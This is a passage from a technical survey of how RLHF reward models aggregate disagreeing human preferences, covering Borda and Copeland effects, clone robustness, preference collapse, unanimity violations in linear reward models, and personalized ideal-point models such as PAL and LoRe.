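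The Borda winner can also lose to another response on both average utility and majority support. In another example from the same paper, response $a$ has utility 10 for 60% of raters and 0 for the rest, $b$ has utility 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and $c$ has utility 2 for everyone. A majority prefers $a$ to each of the others, and its average utility is 6, compared with 2.8 for $b$. But $b$ beats $c$ 90% of the time, which raises its Borda score to 0.60, compared with 0.57 for $a$. The win rates are almost the same as in the Majority population.

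A critic of the Borda count would call $b$ bland. Hardly anyone dislikes it or much wants it, and it wins because it reliably beats something worse. Halpern and colleagues report this as the classic objection to the rule. The objection seems serious for chatbots, where an inoffensive, hedged answer to every question would often do well.

Raters can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. In the Majority population, suppose some of the raters who rank A > B > C claim to prefer C to B but answer truthfully about A. If more than 20% of all raters do this, B's Borda score falls below A's 0.60, and their first choice, A, wins.

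### The winner depends on the other candidates

B owes its win in the Majority population to C, which nobody ranks first. B beats C every time and A beats it only 60% of the time, so each comparison with C helps B more. The effect therefore depends on how often C comes up. Counting a comparison of a response with itself as a tie, the gap between the two Borda scores is

$$\text{Borda}(B) - \text{Borda}(A) = 0.4\,D(C) - 0.1\,\big(1 - D(C)\big) = 0.5\,D(C) - 0.1$$

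A wins if C makes up less than 20% of the comparison candidates, and B wins if C makes up more. The tie convention doesn't affect this result. The fitted scores also predict a 50% win rate for a response against itself, so these comparisons cancel out of the derivation whether or not the developer collects them.

In the Cyclic population, the developer can make any response win by changing how common each one is among the candidates. B wins if all three are equally common. A wins if B makes up half the candidates and A and C make up a quarter each. C wins if A makes up 70% and B and C make up 15% each.

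These proportions can also shift during training, because the model that writes the candidates is changing. Suppose the base policy in the Majority population writes A, B and C equally often, and the developer trains it with $\lambda = 1$ on the scores above. C then falls to 11% of its responses, which is below the 20% threshold. If the developer collects new comparisons of the trained policy's responses, the next reward model ranks A first.

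The same issue arises on leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models and a single Bradley–Terry fit turns their votes into a ranking. Gölz and colleagues point out that this effectively ranks the models by Borda score, so a model's position can depend on which other models are included.

### Near-duplicate responses

A language model asked the same question many times tends to give a few substantive answers in many wordings. Suppose the candidates in the Majority population are three paraphrases of A, two of B and one of C, and raters split evenly between paraphrases of the same answer. C is one candidate in six, so A wins. Adding a second paraphrase of C raises its share to two in seven, and B wins, even though the extra paraphrase adds no information about what anyone prefers.

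A voting rule is independent of clones if adding a copy of one candidate can't affect whether any other candidate wins. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) adapt this idea to reward models in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. Exact copies are easy to delete, so they consider near-copies, which are responses whose embeddings are close together. For any tolerance, however small, they require that adding a response close enough to an existing one changes no existing score by more than that tolerance and gives the two near-copies almost the same score. They prove that the standard loss fails this requirement.

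They fix this by replacing the sampling shares $D(y)$ in the loss with weights $w(y)$. They define a space of possible responses and assign every point in it to the nearest response in the dataset. The weight $w(y)$ is the share of the space assigned to $y$. For example, suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1 and the dataset has responses at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The responses' weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375, respectively. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) changes the weights as follows.

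| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | – | 0.395 |

The original and its near-copy now have a combined weight of 0.42, not far above the 0.375 that the original had alone, and the increase shrinks as the copy gets closer to the original. Under equal sampling, their combined share would have risen from a third to a half. The derivation above also works with $w$ in place of $D$, so the new reward model ranks responses by their weighted average win rate.

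Procaccia and colleagues tried this on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who attached different importance to food, art and romance. With the standard loss, descriptions about romance had the highest average score at first, but those about art overtook them when the researchers added near-copies to the data. With the weighted loss, the average score for each topic barely changed. The experiment covers one prompt with simulated raters, and the researchers draw no conclusion about how common the problem is in real datasets. The proof also assumes many comparisons of every pair, whereas in practice a response may appear in only one comparison.

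With the weighted loss, the result no longer depends on how often the model writes each answer, but it does depend on the embedding. In the Majority population, A wins if C's region covers 15% of the space and B wins if it covers 25%, and the raters' comparisons don't affect the size of that region. The guarantee also requires every rater to value nearby responses nearly equally. An embedding that puts a blunt answer next to a polite one with the same content would treat them as near-copies, even if bluntness is what raters disagree about. The developer also has to decide what the whole space is. Procaccia and colleagues used a high-dimensional cube in the main Paris experiment and got similar results with other choices, but most of such a cube probably corresponds to no text anyone would write.

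### Majority-vote labels

Many developers ask several raters about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule. With enough raters per pair, every win rate becomes 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score is the number of majority contests it wins, which is the score Copeland's rule uses to rank responses.

Under Copeland's rule, A wins two contests in the Majority population, B one and C none, so A comes first. A Condorcet winner always comes first under this rule, however often each response is sampled. In the Cyclic population, each response wins one contest. If the three are sampled equally often, they get the same score and training doesn't change the policy. Otherwise, the winner again depends on the sampling. For example, extra copies of B help A, because A beats B.

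Copeland's rule treats a majority of 51% like one of 99%. In the Majority population, A wins every contest, so no finite score is high enough to fit the labels perfectly. Only penalizing large scores or stopping training early keeps A's score from growing without limit. The resulting scores imply far more certainty than a 60% majority justifies.

Panels are often too small to reproduce Copeland's rule. With three raters drawn at random for each pair, a response that 60% of people prefer wins the panel's vote only 64.8% of the time. The Borda scores computed from panel votes are 0.648 for A and 0.676 for B, so B still wins. With five raters per pair, the scores are 0.683 for A and 0.659 for B, so A wins. A developer who moves from three raters to five to reduce noise could change the model's answer without meaning to.

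Both rules need only the table of win rates. Many other voting rules need more information. Plurality, for example, counts how many raters rank each output first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that among rules that give points for each place in a rater's ranking, the Borda count is essentially the only one that a developer can compute from win rates.

### From small gaps in score to a one-sided policy

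The trained policy depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as on which response scores highest. A gap of $\Delta$ multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response against the lower-scoring one by $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$. The table shows the trained policy if the base policy produces all three responses equally often.

| KL penalty | Majority population (A / B / C) | Cyclic population (A / B / C) |
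|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 1$ | 38% / 51% / 11% | 35% / 38% / 27% |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 5% / 95% / 0% | 33% / 65% / 2% |
| $\lambda = 0.02$ | 0% / 100% / 0% | 3% / 97% / 0% |

In the bottom row, a gap of 0.07 in the scores leads the policy for the Cyclic population to almost always give an answer that 65% of raters consider worse than A.

Training can all but eliminate what a minority prefers, even when the reward scores are perfectly accurate. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. In their example, raters split 51 to 49 between two responses, and with no KL penalty, the best policy always gives the more popular one.

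Their main concern, however, is collapse caused by the base policy itself. Suppose 60% of raters prefer $y'$ to $y$, but the base policy writes $y$ 99 times for every $y'$. With $\lambda = 1$, training multiplies the odds of $y'$ by 1.5, which brings it to about 1.5% of the pair's combined probability, so here the majority's choice has almost vanished. Lowering $\lambda$ to about 0.08 would produce the 60 to 40 split, but a prompt with different starting odds would need a different value.

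Xiao and colleagues found very lopsided starting odds when they drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The base model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more spread out. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since the probability of a text shrinks with every word. This is weaker evidence of collapse than it sounds, because each response is one exact text among the thousands that could express the same opinion. A model may give one text a much higher probability than another and still produce both opinions often.

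One variant of RLHF removes the influence of the base policy by replacing the KL penalty with a reward for variety, $-\log \pi(y)$. The best policy is then proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, which matches the reward model's choice probabilities. Used alone, this reward made OPT-1.3B produce gibberish, because nothing kept the policy near normal language. The revised method therefore applies it only to responses that are reasonably likely under the base model and keeps a KL-style penalty for the rest. The paper's measure of the mismatch between policy and reward model is zero for a perfect match. On Llama-2-7B, the revised method scored 1.57, compared with 2.23 for standard RLHF. On OPT-1.3B, it scored 0.68, compared with 1.16.

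A policy that perfectly matches the reward model can still go against the raters' preferences. In the Majority population, it would give C 11% of the time, although every rater prefers B to C.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. They call the approach distributional preference learning. In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $s(y)$, and training fits them to the comparisons with

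$$P(y \succ y') = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y) - \mu(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2 + s(y')^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In the other version, the model assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. A wide spread is meant to flag a response that people judge differently, and it should remain wide however much data the developer collects.

The first version can match the Majority population's win rates as closely as the developer likes by giving A a wide spread and B and C very narrow ones. A's wide spread correctly reflects that raters disagree about it. The first version cannot fit the Cyclic population, because in any pair the response with the higher mean wins more than half the time, which rules out cycles.

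The main experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged half the comparisons by which response was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. The prompts largely revealed which half a comparison came from, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the mixture without indicating which standard applied to each comparison. They measured hidden disagreement with $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses' means. A lower $r^2$ indicates more hidden disagreement. For the version with a mean and standard deviation, $r^2$ was 0.89 on helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on the mixture. The method therefore detected the conflict between the two standards, though the researchers had made that conflict large.

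They also tested whether the spread could help a reward model resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. They took one safe and one harmful response to each of 187 such prompts and counted how often the reward model preferred the harmful one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the model agreed with human raters about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

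| Reward model trained on the mixture | Preferred the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, scored by the 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, scored by the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When the researchers scored responses by the mean, predicting a spread made the reward model slightly worse on jailbreaks. The improvement came from scoring each response by the bottom of its range, which penalizes answers that look good by one standard and terrible by the other. This caution makes sense when people disagree about harm. But in the Majority population, it would rank A last, below a response that nobody ranks first, because 40% of raters have a different taste.

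The method also can't detect disagreement that doesn't show up in the win rates. For example, if half the people rank A > B > C and the other half rank C > B > A, every win rate is 50%, so equal means fit the data perfectly with any spread, including zero.

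## Why a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference

When a developer can set each response's score independently, the fitted scores preserve every preference that all raters share. Real reward models compute all their scores from the same parameters. This lets them score responses that no rater has seen, but training then can't raise one score without changing others.

Everyone in the Majority population prefers B to C. Suppose a reward model scores each response by multiplying a single feature by a weight, and the feature is 1 for A, 0.1 for C and 0 for B. A positive weight ranks the responses A, C, B, and a negative weight ranks them B, C, A. If the three pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest at a weight of about 0.31, which puts C above B. This weight matches the preference of 60% of raters on the two comparisons with A, where the feature values differ a lot.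 It reverses everyone's preference between B and C, but their feature values differ by only 0.1, so the mistake adds little to the loss.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) divides a reward model's avoidable loss into a part due to distinctions that the features miss and a part due to preferences that no single score can fit. Better features can reduce the first part, but in the Cyclic population the second part remains however good the features are. The reversal of B and C has a different cause. The feature distinguishes all three responses, but a formula with only one weight is too simple to turn it into the right scores.

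### The linear setting

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest reward models with shared parameters. As in their later paper on how few queries a developer needs, each response $y$ has a known list of features $\phi(y)$, and each rater ranks responses by a weighted sum of them. A rater's weights give that rater's direction. The reward model's score is also a weighted sum:

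$$r(y) = w \cdot \phi(y)$$

The features might come from a language model with its last layer removed. The developer fits only the weights $w$. Halpern and colleagues call this a convenient special case, because developers often train the features along with the weights.

Ge and colleagues ask whether the fitted scores meet two requirements, unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. Pairwise majority consistency means that if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some choice of weights can produce that ranking, then the fitted scores must produce it.

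The usual loss can violate unanimity only when responses share parameters. But it can fail pairwise majority consistency even when each response's score can be set independently. In the Majority population, for example, it ranks B above A although most people prefer A.

### One rater and a limit on the weights

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that a reward model can reverse a preference of a single, consistent rater if the length of its weight vector is limited. Suppose the rater's direction is (0.5, 1), and the responses are $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 0)$ and $c = (-0.1, 0.1)$. The rater's utilities are 0.5 for $a$, 0 for $b$ and 0.05 for $c$, so the rater prefers $c$ to $b$.

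If the weights must have length 1, the loss is smallest at about (0.998, 0.055). These weights give $b$ a score of 0 and $c$ a score of −0.094. The table compares the weights with the rater's own direction, scaled to length 1.

| Comparison | Loss with the rater's direction | Loss with the best weights |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ over $b$ | 0.494 | 0.314 |
| $a$ over $c$ | 0.512 | 0.289 |
| $c$ over $b$ | 0.671 | 0.741 |
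| Total | 1.677 | 1.344 |

The rater's direction gets all three comparisons right, but by small margins, and the logistic loss is lower when margins are wider. Turning the weights toward the first feature widens the margins of $a$ over the other two responses, which lowers the loss by 0.40. It also puts $c$ and $b$ in the wrong order, but this raises the loss by only 0.07 because their features are so similar.

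Without a limit on the length of the weights, the developer could push all three losses toward zero by multiplying the rater's direction by a huge number. In this example, $c$ overtakes $b$ once the limit exceeds about 4.3.

### Disagreement has the same effect

Developers don't have to set a limit for this to happen, because disagreement between raters creates one. If a share $p$ of raters prefer $y$ to $y'$, and $t$ is the gap between the two scores, the pair adds

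$$-p \log \sigma(t) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-t)$$

to the loss. This is smallest at $t = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and grows without limit in both directions. For a 60 to 40 split, the best gap is 0.41. When raters disagree about enough different directions, very long weights would make some of these gaps far too wide, so the best weights have a finite length.

With two features, a reward model can assign any scores to three responses that don't lie on a line, so the fitted model respects unanimous preferences, but with four responses it can reverse them. In the invented example below, 60% of raters like playful answers and 40% dislike them equally strongly. Everyone likes accuracy, but only half as strongly as they like or dislike playfulness.

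| Response | Playfulness | Accuracy | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.007 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.235 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 0.505 |

In this example, raters make no mistakes, and the developer compares every pair of responses equally often. The best-fitting weights are 0.235 for playfulness and −0.066 for accuracy. Everyone prefers response 2 to response 1, but response 2 gets the lower score because the model gives a negative weight to accuracy, the one quality everyone likes.

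The penalty on accuracy comes from the comparisons that divide raters. Every pair except 1 and 2 splits 60 to 40, so the loss on each of those pairs is lowest when the two rewards differ by 0.41. Response 4 is three times as playful as response 3, so a weight on playfulness large enough to give response 3 that gap would put response 4 too far ahead. A negative weight on accuracy reduces that lead. The unanimous comparison pushes the accuracy weight up, but only weakly, because responses 1 and 2 differ so little.

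The gap is only 0.007 here, but it can be larger for responses outside the data because the model scores them with the same weights. Every rater would prefer a new answer with no playfulness and an accuracy of 3 to response 1, yet the model scores the new answer 0.2 lower. At a KL penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, policy training would multiply the odds of the inaccurate response 1 against the new answer by about seven.

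### How general the failure is

Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen with many loss functions. Let $\ell(x)$ be the loss when the rejected response scores $x$ more than the chosen one. Their theorem applies if $\ell$ falls below $\ell(0)$ somewhere and is either strictly convex or both convex and nondecreasing. The logistic, hinge and exponential losses all qualify. For any such loss, there are responses and raters for which the best linear scores violate both requirements, even if the developer knows every rater's full ranking.

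Their proof uses three responses and a near-copy of each. Two groups of raters disagree about the originals but all prefer one of the copies to its original, but the best weights reverse that preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports that the published proof contains an incorrect weight vector, but that correcting the vector establishes the theorem.

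Both requirements can still fail when the reward model is more flexible, even with only two features and three raters. Hollender and Kraiczy show this for linear raters and a reward that can be any polynomial up to a fixed degree $k$. They assume that the loss is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero.

The proof starts with two identical responses and computes the best free scores for the whole set. It then chooses features for the other responses so that a simple formula gives exactly these scores. The formula's value falls as either feature rises. With enough responses, no other polynomial of degree $k$ matches the scores. The proof then improves one of the identical responses very slightly on both features. All raters now prefer it to the other, but the best polynomial hardly changes, so it gives the improved response a lower score. The construction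 needs $k(k+1)+2$ responses, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for a polynomial of degree 10.

They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. For every fixed width of at least two, unanimity can fail under some finite limit on the size of the parameters.

These theorems show that for each size of model some dataset causes a reversal, and the constructed datasets grow with the model. They don't show that large reward models often reverse unanimous preferences. A network flexible enough to give every training response its best-fitting unconstrained score would respect unanimity on those responses, though perhaps not on new ones. The proofs also keep the features fixed and rely on a pair of almost identical responses. Hollender and Kraiczy only conjecture that the result extends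 to deeper networks and transformers, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical.

### Principles as voters

Hundreds of raters rarely agree unanimously, but Halpern and colleagues argue that the requirement still matters because a unanimous preference is the strongest signal raters can give and every standard voting rule respects it. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that it also matters because the "voters" need not be people.

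Some developers have raters or AI models compare responses against written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Each principle can then be treated as a voter, with its vote going to the response that follows it better. Suppose the principles are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. If one response is better than another on all three, unanimity requires the reward model to score it higher. The three principles will favor the same response in many pairs, and a reward model that reversed those shared preferences would be hard to defend.

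The linear setting may also suit principles better than it suits people. Some research suggests that language models represent certain concepts as directions in their internal features, so "less toxic" might correspond to one direction. A person's taste is less likely to correspond to a single direction. Using principles still requires someone to choose them and decide how much each counts, which is another aggregation problem.

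### Building the requirements into the rule

Ge and colleagues prove that training on majority-vote labels restores pairwise majority consistency for essentially any nondecreasing loss, but that no linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority can guarantee unanimity. Sometimes no weights can satisfy every majority, so the rule must overrule one. It may overrule a unanimous preference, because majority labels don't distinguish unanimous preferences from other majorities.

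Their alternative is called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It gives each response a Copeland score, the number of majority contests it wins, and fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the remaining response with the highest Copeland score that some set of weights can rank there. Those weights must also preserve the places already filled and every unanimous preference. Checking this takes a series of linear programs, which are optimization problems that computers solve efficiently. The number of programs grows with the square of the number of responses.

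The rule satisfies both requirements. In the four-response example, it returns the majority's ranking, 4, 3, 2, 1, and gives accuracy a positive weight. But it decides only the order and accepts any weights that produce it. The gaps between the scores therefore don't reflect how many raters agree, although policy training depends on those gaps. Nasipuri and colleagues add that the rule returns nothing if no weights respect all the unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every rater is linear, which a developer can't check without full rankings.

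### Balancing the comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss and change the data. They prove that linear scores satisfy unanimity if the differences between the compared responses' features cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths. They assume at least two raters with different directions and a loss that is convex, nondecreasing, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero. The result holds for every possible pair of responses, including pairs that no rater has compared.

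The proof relies on symmetry. When comparisons are evenly spread, a rater's contribution to the loss depends only on the length of the weights and their angle to the rater's direction, and a smaller angle gives a smaller loss. If the weights went against a unanimous preference, the developer could rotate them to reduce their angle to every rater's direction. This would lower each rater's contribution to the loss, so the original weights could not have minimized it.

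Evenly spread directions are not enough if the lengths of the differences vary. The developer can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. In the one-rater example, this puts $c$ back above $b$, though only by about 0.0002, since two of the three comparisons still point in nearly the same direction. In the four-response example, it makes the weight on accuracy positive. Asking about responses 1 and 2 a little over twice as often as about the other pairs would also make that weight positive.

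The theorem assumes that raters never make mistakes, so it doesn't account for a drawback of rescaling. Real raters often choose almost at random between nearly identical responses, and rescaling gives those choices as much influence as clear ones. Covering all directions is also harder than equalizing lengths when each response has hundreds of features, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons a developer would need.

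Balanced data still don't guarantee pairwise majority consistency, but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it should be required. If 51% of raters share one direction and 49% share another, the requirement makes the reward model follow the larger group completely, and a shift of two percentage points would make it follow the other group instead.

### Correcting individual scores

Nasipuri and colleagues let each response in the data depart from the linear formula by its own correction, $\varepsilon_y$:

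$$r(y) = w \cdot \phi(y) + \varepsilon_y$$

A linear program finds the smallest total correction to the scores that puts the preferred response ahead by a fixed margin in every unanimous and majority pair. If the majority preferences form cycles, the method first drops enough of them to break the cycles, but it never drops a unanimous preference. The corrected scores satisfy both requirements whatever the raters' preferences.

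A new response has no correction, so the developer can use only the linear part, which the guarantee doesn't cover. A second version of the program therefore adds a penalty for each pair in which the linear part alone misses the margin.

They tested the linear part on data from Google DeepMind in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. Each test used 2,000 statements on 500 topics. The table shows the share of pairs that the penalized version and a linear Bradley–Terry model each put in the wrong order.

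| Features per statement | Unanimous pairs, penalized | Unanimous pairs, Bradley–Terry | All pairs, penalized | All pairs, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 9.26% | 8.34% | 23.48% | 25.71% |
| 200 | 8.44% | 6.70% | 22.12% | 24.40% |
| 500 | 5.07% | 3.34% | 13.31% | 20.50% |
| 768 | 0.44% | 2.24% | 1.39% | 17.51% |

The paper's headline figure is a 16.12% reduction in violations. This is a drop of 16.12 percentage points, from 17.51% to 1.39%, or a relative reduction of about 92%. But the paper counts violations on the same comparisons used to fit the weights. The 2,000 statements provide at most 1,500 independent differences within topics, and 768 weights can fit many of them without capturing anything that holds for new statements.

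The comparison may also put Bradley–Terry at a disadvantage. Nasipuri and colleagues limited every weight to between −1 and 1 for both methods and stopped the Bradley–Terry fit after at most 100 steps. The limit on weights hardly affects the linear program, which requires a margin of only 0.00001. But the Bradley–Terry loss is lower when margins are wider, so the limit can cause the kind of reversal seen with one rater.

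The Bradley–Terry fit reversed fewer unanimous pairs than the penalized version in every row except the last. This is probably because it counts votes, so a 5 to 0 preference affects the fit more than a 3 to 2 preference, while the linear program penalizes both equally. A unanimous vote of five people is weak evidence of a unanimous population. If 80% of people prefer one statement to another, all five members of a random group will share that preference about a third of the time.

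## Placing each rater at an ideal point

Most of the methods covered so far give each response a single score, however much raters disagree. If the data record who made each choice, a developer can instead model each rater and decide afterwards how to combine the models. Most raters answer too few questions to fit a separate reward model for each, so the developer has to assume that raters resemble each other in some simple way. One of the oldest such assumptions is that raters and responses can be placed as points on the same map.

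### How distance differs from a weighted sum

The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed the ideal-point model in 1950. In this model, a rater at point $a$ prefers whichever response has the nearer point $x$. Versions with noise usually compare squared distances, so a rater chooses almost at random between two responses that are about equally far away. Taking minus the squared distance as the rater's utility and expanding it gives

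$$-\|a-x\|^2 = 2\,a\cdot x \;-\; \|x\|^2 \;-\; \|a\|^2$$

The term $\|a\|^2$ is the same for every response, so it does not affect the rater's choices. The term $2\,a\cdot x$ is a weighted sum of the response's features, like the linear scores in the previous section. Those scores have no $\|x\|^2$ term, which depends only on the response and lowers its utility by the same amount for every rater.

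Without the squared term, a rater who likes long answers would always prefer a longer one. The term adds a penalty that grows with the square of the number of words, while the benefit grows only in proportion to that number, so utility peaks at the rater's ideal point and then falls.

The extra term also allows more kinds of rater. If responses A, B and C lie at 0, 1 and 1.8 on a line, a weighted sum of this one coordinate can rank them only from left to right or from right to left, whereas ideal points allow four rankings.

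| Rater's ideal point | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | A > B > C |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | B > A > C |
| 0.9 to 1.4 | B > C > A |
| Above 1.4 | C > B > A |

The two remaining rankings put B last, which no rater on this line can do because B lies between A and C.

A developer who already knows where the responses are on the map can ask each rater far fewer questions. When a rater chooses B over A, the developer learns that the rater's ideal point is closer to B than to A, which also settles other comparisons the rater was never asked about. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) cites a result that ranking $m$ responses for one rater takes a number of comparisons that grows like $d \log m$ on a map with $d$ dimensions, compared with $m \log m$ without a map. Ignoring constants, ranking 1,000 responses in two dimensions takes about 20 comparisons instead of 10,000.

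### How PAL fits the map

PAL learns the map and the raters' positions together. It starts from the embeddings of an existing language or image model, which place similar outputs close together. People may not judge similarity in the same way, however, so PAL also learns a transformation of these embeddings. The version called Model A works as follows:

1. An existing model, which PAL leaves unchanged, turns each prompt and response into an embedding.
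2. A small neural network $f$ maps the embedding to a point in a shared space.
3. The developer chooses a number $K$ of prototypes, $p_1, \dots, p_K$, which are ideal points of imaginary raters. Each real rater $i$ gets $K$ weights that are never negative and add up to 1, and the rater's ideal point is the weighted average $a_i = \sum_k w_{ik}\,p_k$.
4. For each comparison, PAL computes the squared distance from $f(a_i)$ to the chosen response and to the rejected one. Training adjusts the network, the prototypes and the weights so that the chosen response is nearer.

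To add a new rater, the developer freezes the network and the prototypes and fits only the $K$ weights, which takes far fewer answers than fitting a whole reward model. For a rater who has not answered any questions, PAL uses the average of the existing raters' weights.

The prototypes limit which raters PAL can represent. If they are at 0 and 1.3 on the line above, PAL can only place raters within that range. Someone who ranks C first has an ideal point above 1.4, so PAL would place them at 1.3 and wrongly predict that they prefer B to C. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding prototypes over time.

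In Model B, the ideal point can change with the prompt, and PAL scores responses by an inner product. Chen and colleagues still call this a distance because they assume that all the vectors have the same length. This makes $\|x\|^2$ the same for every response, so distance and inner product rank responses in the same order. But Model B can no longer represent a response as having too much of something, except through the directions that the network learns. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) also uses an inner product in its implementation of PAL. A good result for "PAL" is therefore often no evidence for scoring by distance.

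### Results on invented and real disagreement

Chen and colleagues first tested PAL on simulated raters with built-in disagreements. When raters chose by distance from their ideal points, using several prototypes instead of one improved Model A's accuracy by about 7%. But with too few answers per rater, the extra prototypes could make predictions worse. In another test, each simulated rater had one interest, such as art or mathematics, and agreed only with statements that matched it. Model B's accuracy approached 100% once it had as many prototypes as there were interests and enough answers from each rater.

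They also added color filters to Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between AI-generated images, to create two groups with different tastes. In one version, Model B predicted 95.2% of choices correctly, compared with 75.4% for a model that used one taste for all raters.

Extra prototypes helped much less with real disagreement. On a dataset of Reddit summaries that recorded rater IDs, Model A's accuracy for known raters was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. A rival method scored 61.7%, but it relied on a fine-tuned model with 6 billion parameters, whereas PAL trained only 594,000 parameters.

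On the original Pick-a-Pic images, Model A scored 69.3% and Model B 71.1%, close to the 71.9% of PickScore, a reward model made by fine-tuning a much larger network. On newer test images that neither had trained on, Model B scored 70.0% and PickScore 68.0%. The conference version of *PAL* (Chen et al., 2025) reports beating the best other method by 2.5% on the newer dataset, with 156 times fewer learned parameters. These results are evidence that PAL takes little compute to train, but they don't show that modeling disagreement helps, because Chen and colleagues write that PAL could beat existing reward models even with a single prototype.

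Chen and colleagues attribute this to how developers collect the data. Labelers often receive a strict rubric, and companies may keep only those who apply it as intended. For the Reddit summaries, the researchers who built the dataset kept labelers who agreed closely enough with the researchers' own answers. In Pick-a-Pic's training set, people disagreed on only 701 of the 12,487 image pairs that several of them judged. Chen and colleagues conclude that a rigid rubric removes differences in taste because people who follow it are applying someone else's criteria.

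That explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments had the same raters judge the same pairs with and without a rubric. The rubric also can't fully explain the Pick-a-Pic results. The validation and test sets contain no disagreements in 2,714 such pairs, whereas at the training set's rate there would be about 150. How those pairs were selected probably matters too.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses pairs of responses that are similar in general quality, but only one of which suits a particular user's needs. Leading reward models do poorly on these pairs, which suggests that high accuracy on ordinary preference data is a poor indicator of how well a model predicts individual tastes.

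### Individual models without a distance

Raters can share information without sharing a map. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, train a reward model to output several scores for each response instead of one, and they give each rater a personal set of weights on those scores:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{ib}\,R_b(x,y)$$

One score might come to reflect detail and another brevity, though nobody labels them in advance. Training fits the scores and weights together using the usual Bradley–Terry loss, averaged within each rater so that raters with many comparisons don't dominate. For a new rater, the developer keeps the shared scores and fits only the weights. Freedman (2026) reports in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* that Shenfeld and colleagues needed as few as ten comparisons for this step.

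*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a similar model and shows why it needs fewer weights than a separate model for each rater. With 1,000 raters and an embedding of 1,000 numbers, separate linear reward models need a million weights. With ten shared scores, the developer needs 10,000 weights to define the scores and ten more for each rater, or 20,000 in total. Park and colleagues also consider sorting raters into clusters and training one model per cluster. More clusters fit individual tastes more closely, but each cluster has less data.

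LoRe and PAL are closer than they look. Because a PAL rater's weights add up to 1,

$$\sum_k w_{ik}\,\|p_k - x\|^2 = \|a_i - x\|^2 + \sum_k w_{ik}\,\|p_k - a_i\|^2$$

The last term doesn't depend on the response, so a rater at a weighted average of the prototypes ranks responses exactly as a weighted average of the prototypes' utilities would. If PAL averages the prototypes after mapping them into the shared space, or if the mapping is linear, Model A is a version of LoRe in which every shared score has a peak. Bose and colleagues make the same point about Model B. Using distance therefore restricts the shared scores, which should help or hurt depending on whether the restriction is true.

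Variational preference learning, a 2024 method by Poddar and colleagues, imposes less structure. One network summarizes a rater's past comparisons as a list of numbers, called a latent variable. A second network uses that list to score responses. The method needs no fitting for a new rater, because the first network computes the list directly from their answers. Training adds noise to the list so that the second network gives sensible scores for raters who weren't in the training data. Bose and colleagues, who propose a competing method, argue that variational preference learning and PAL both need a lot of data from each rater.

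Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, let raters differ in something else, which is how reliably they choose the better response. In ordinary DPO, one fixed number determines how sharply choices depend on the gap between two responses. MixDPO draws choice sharpness from a distribution and learns its shape during training:

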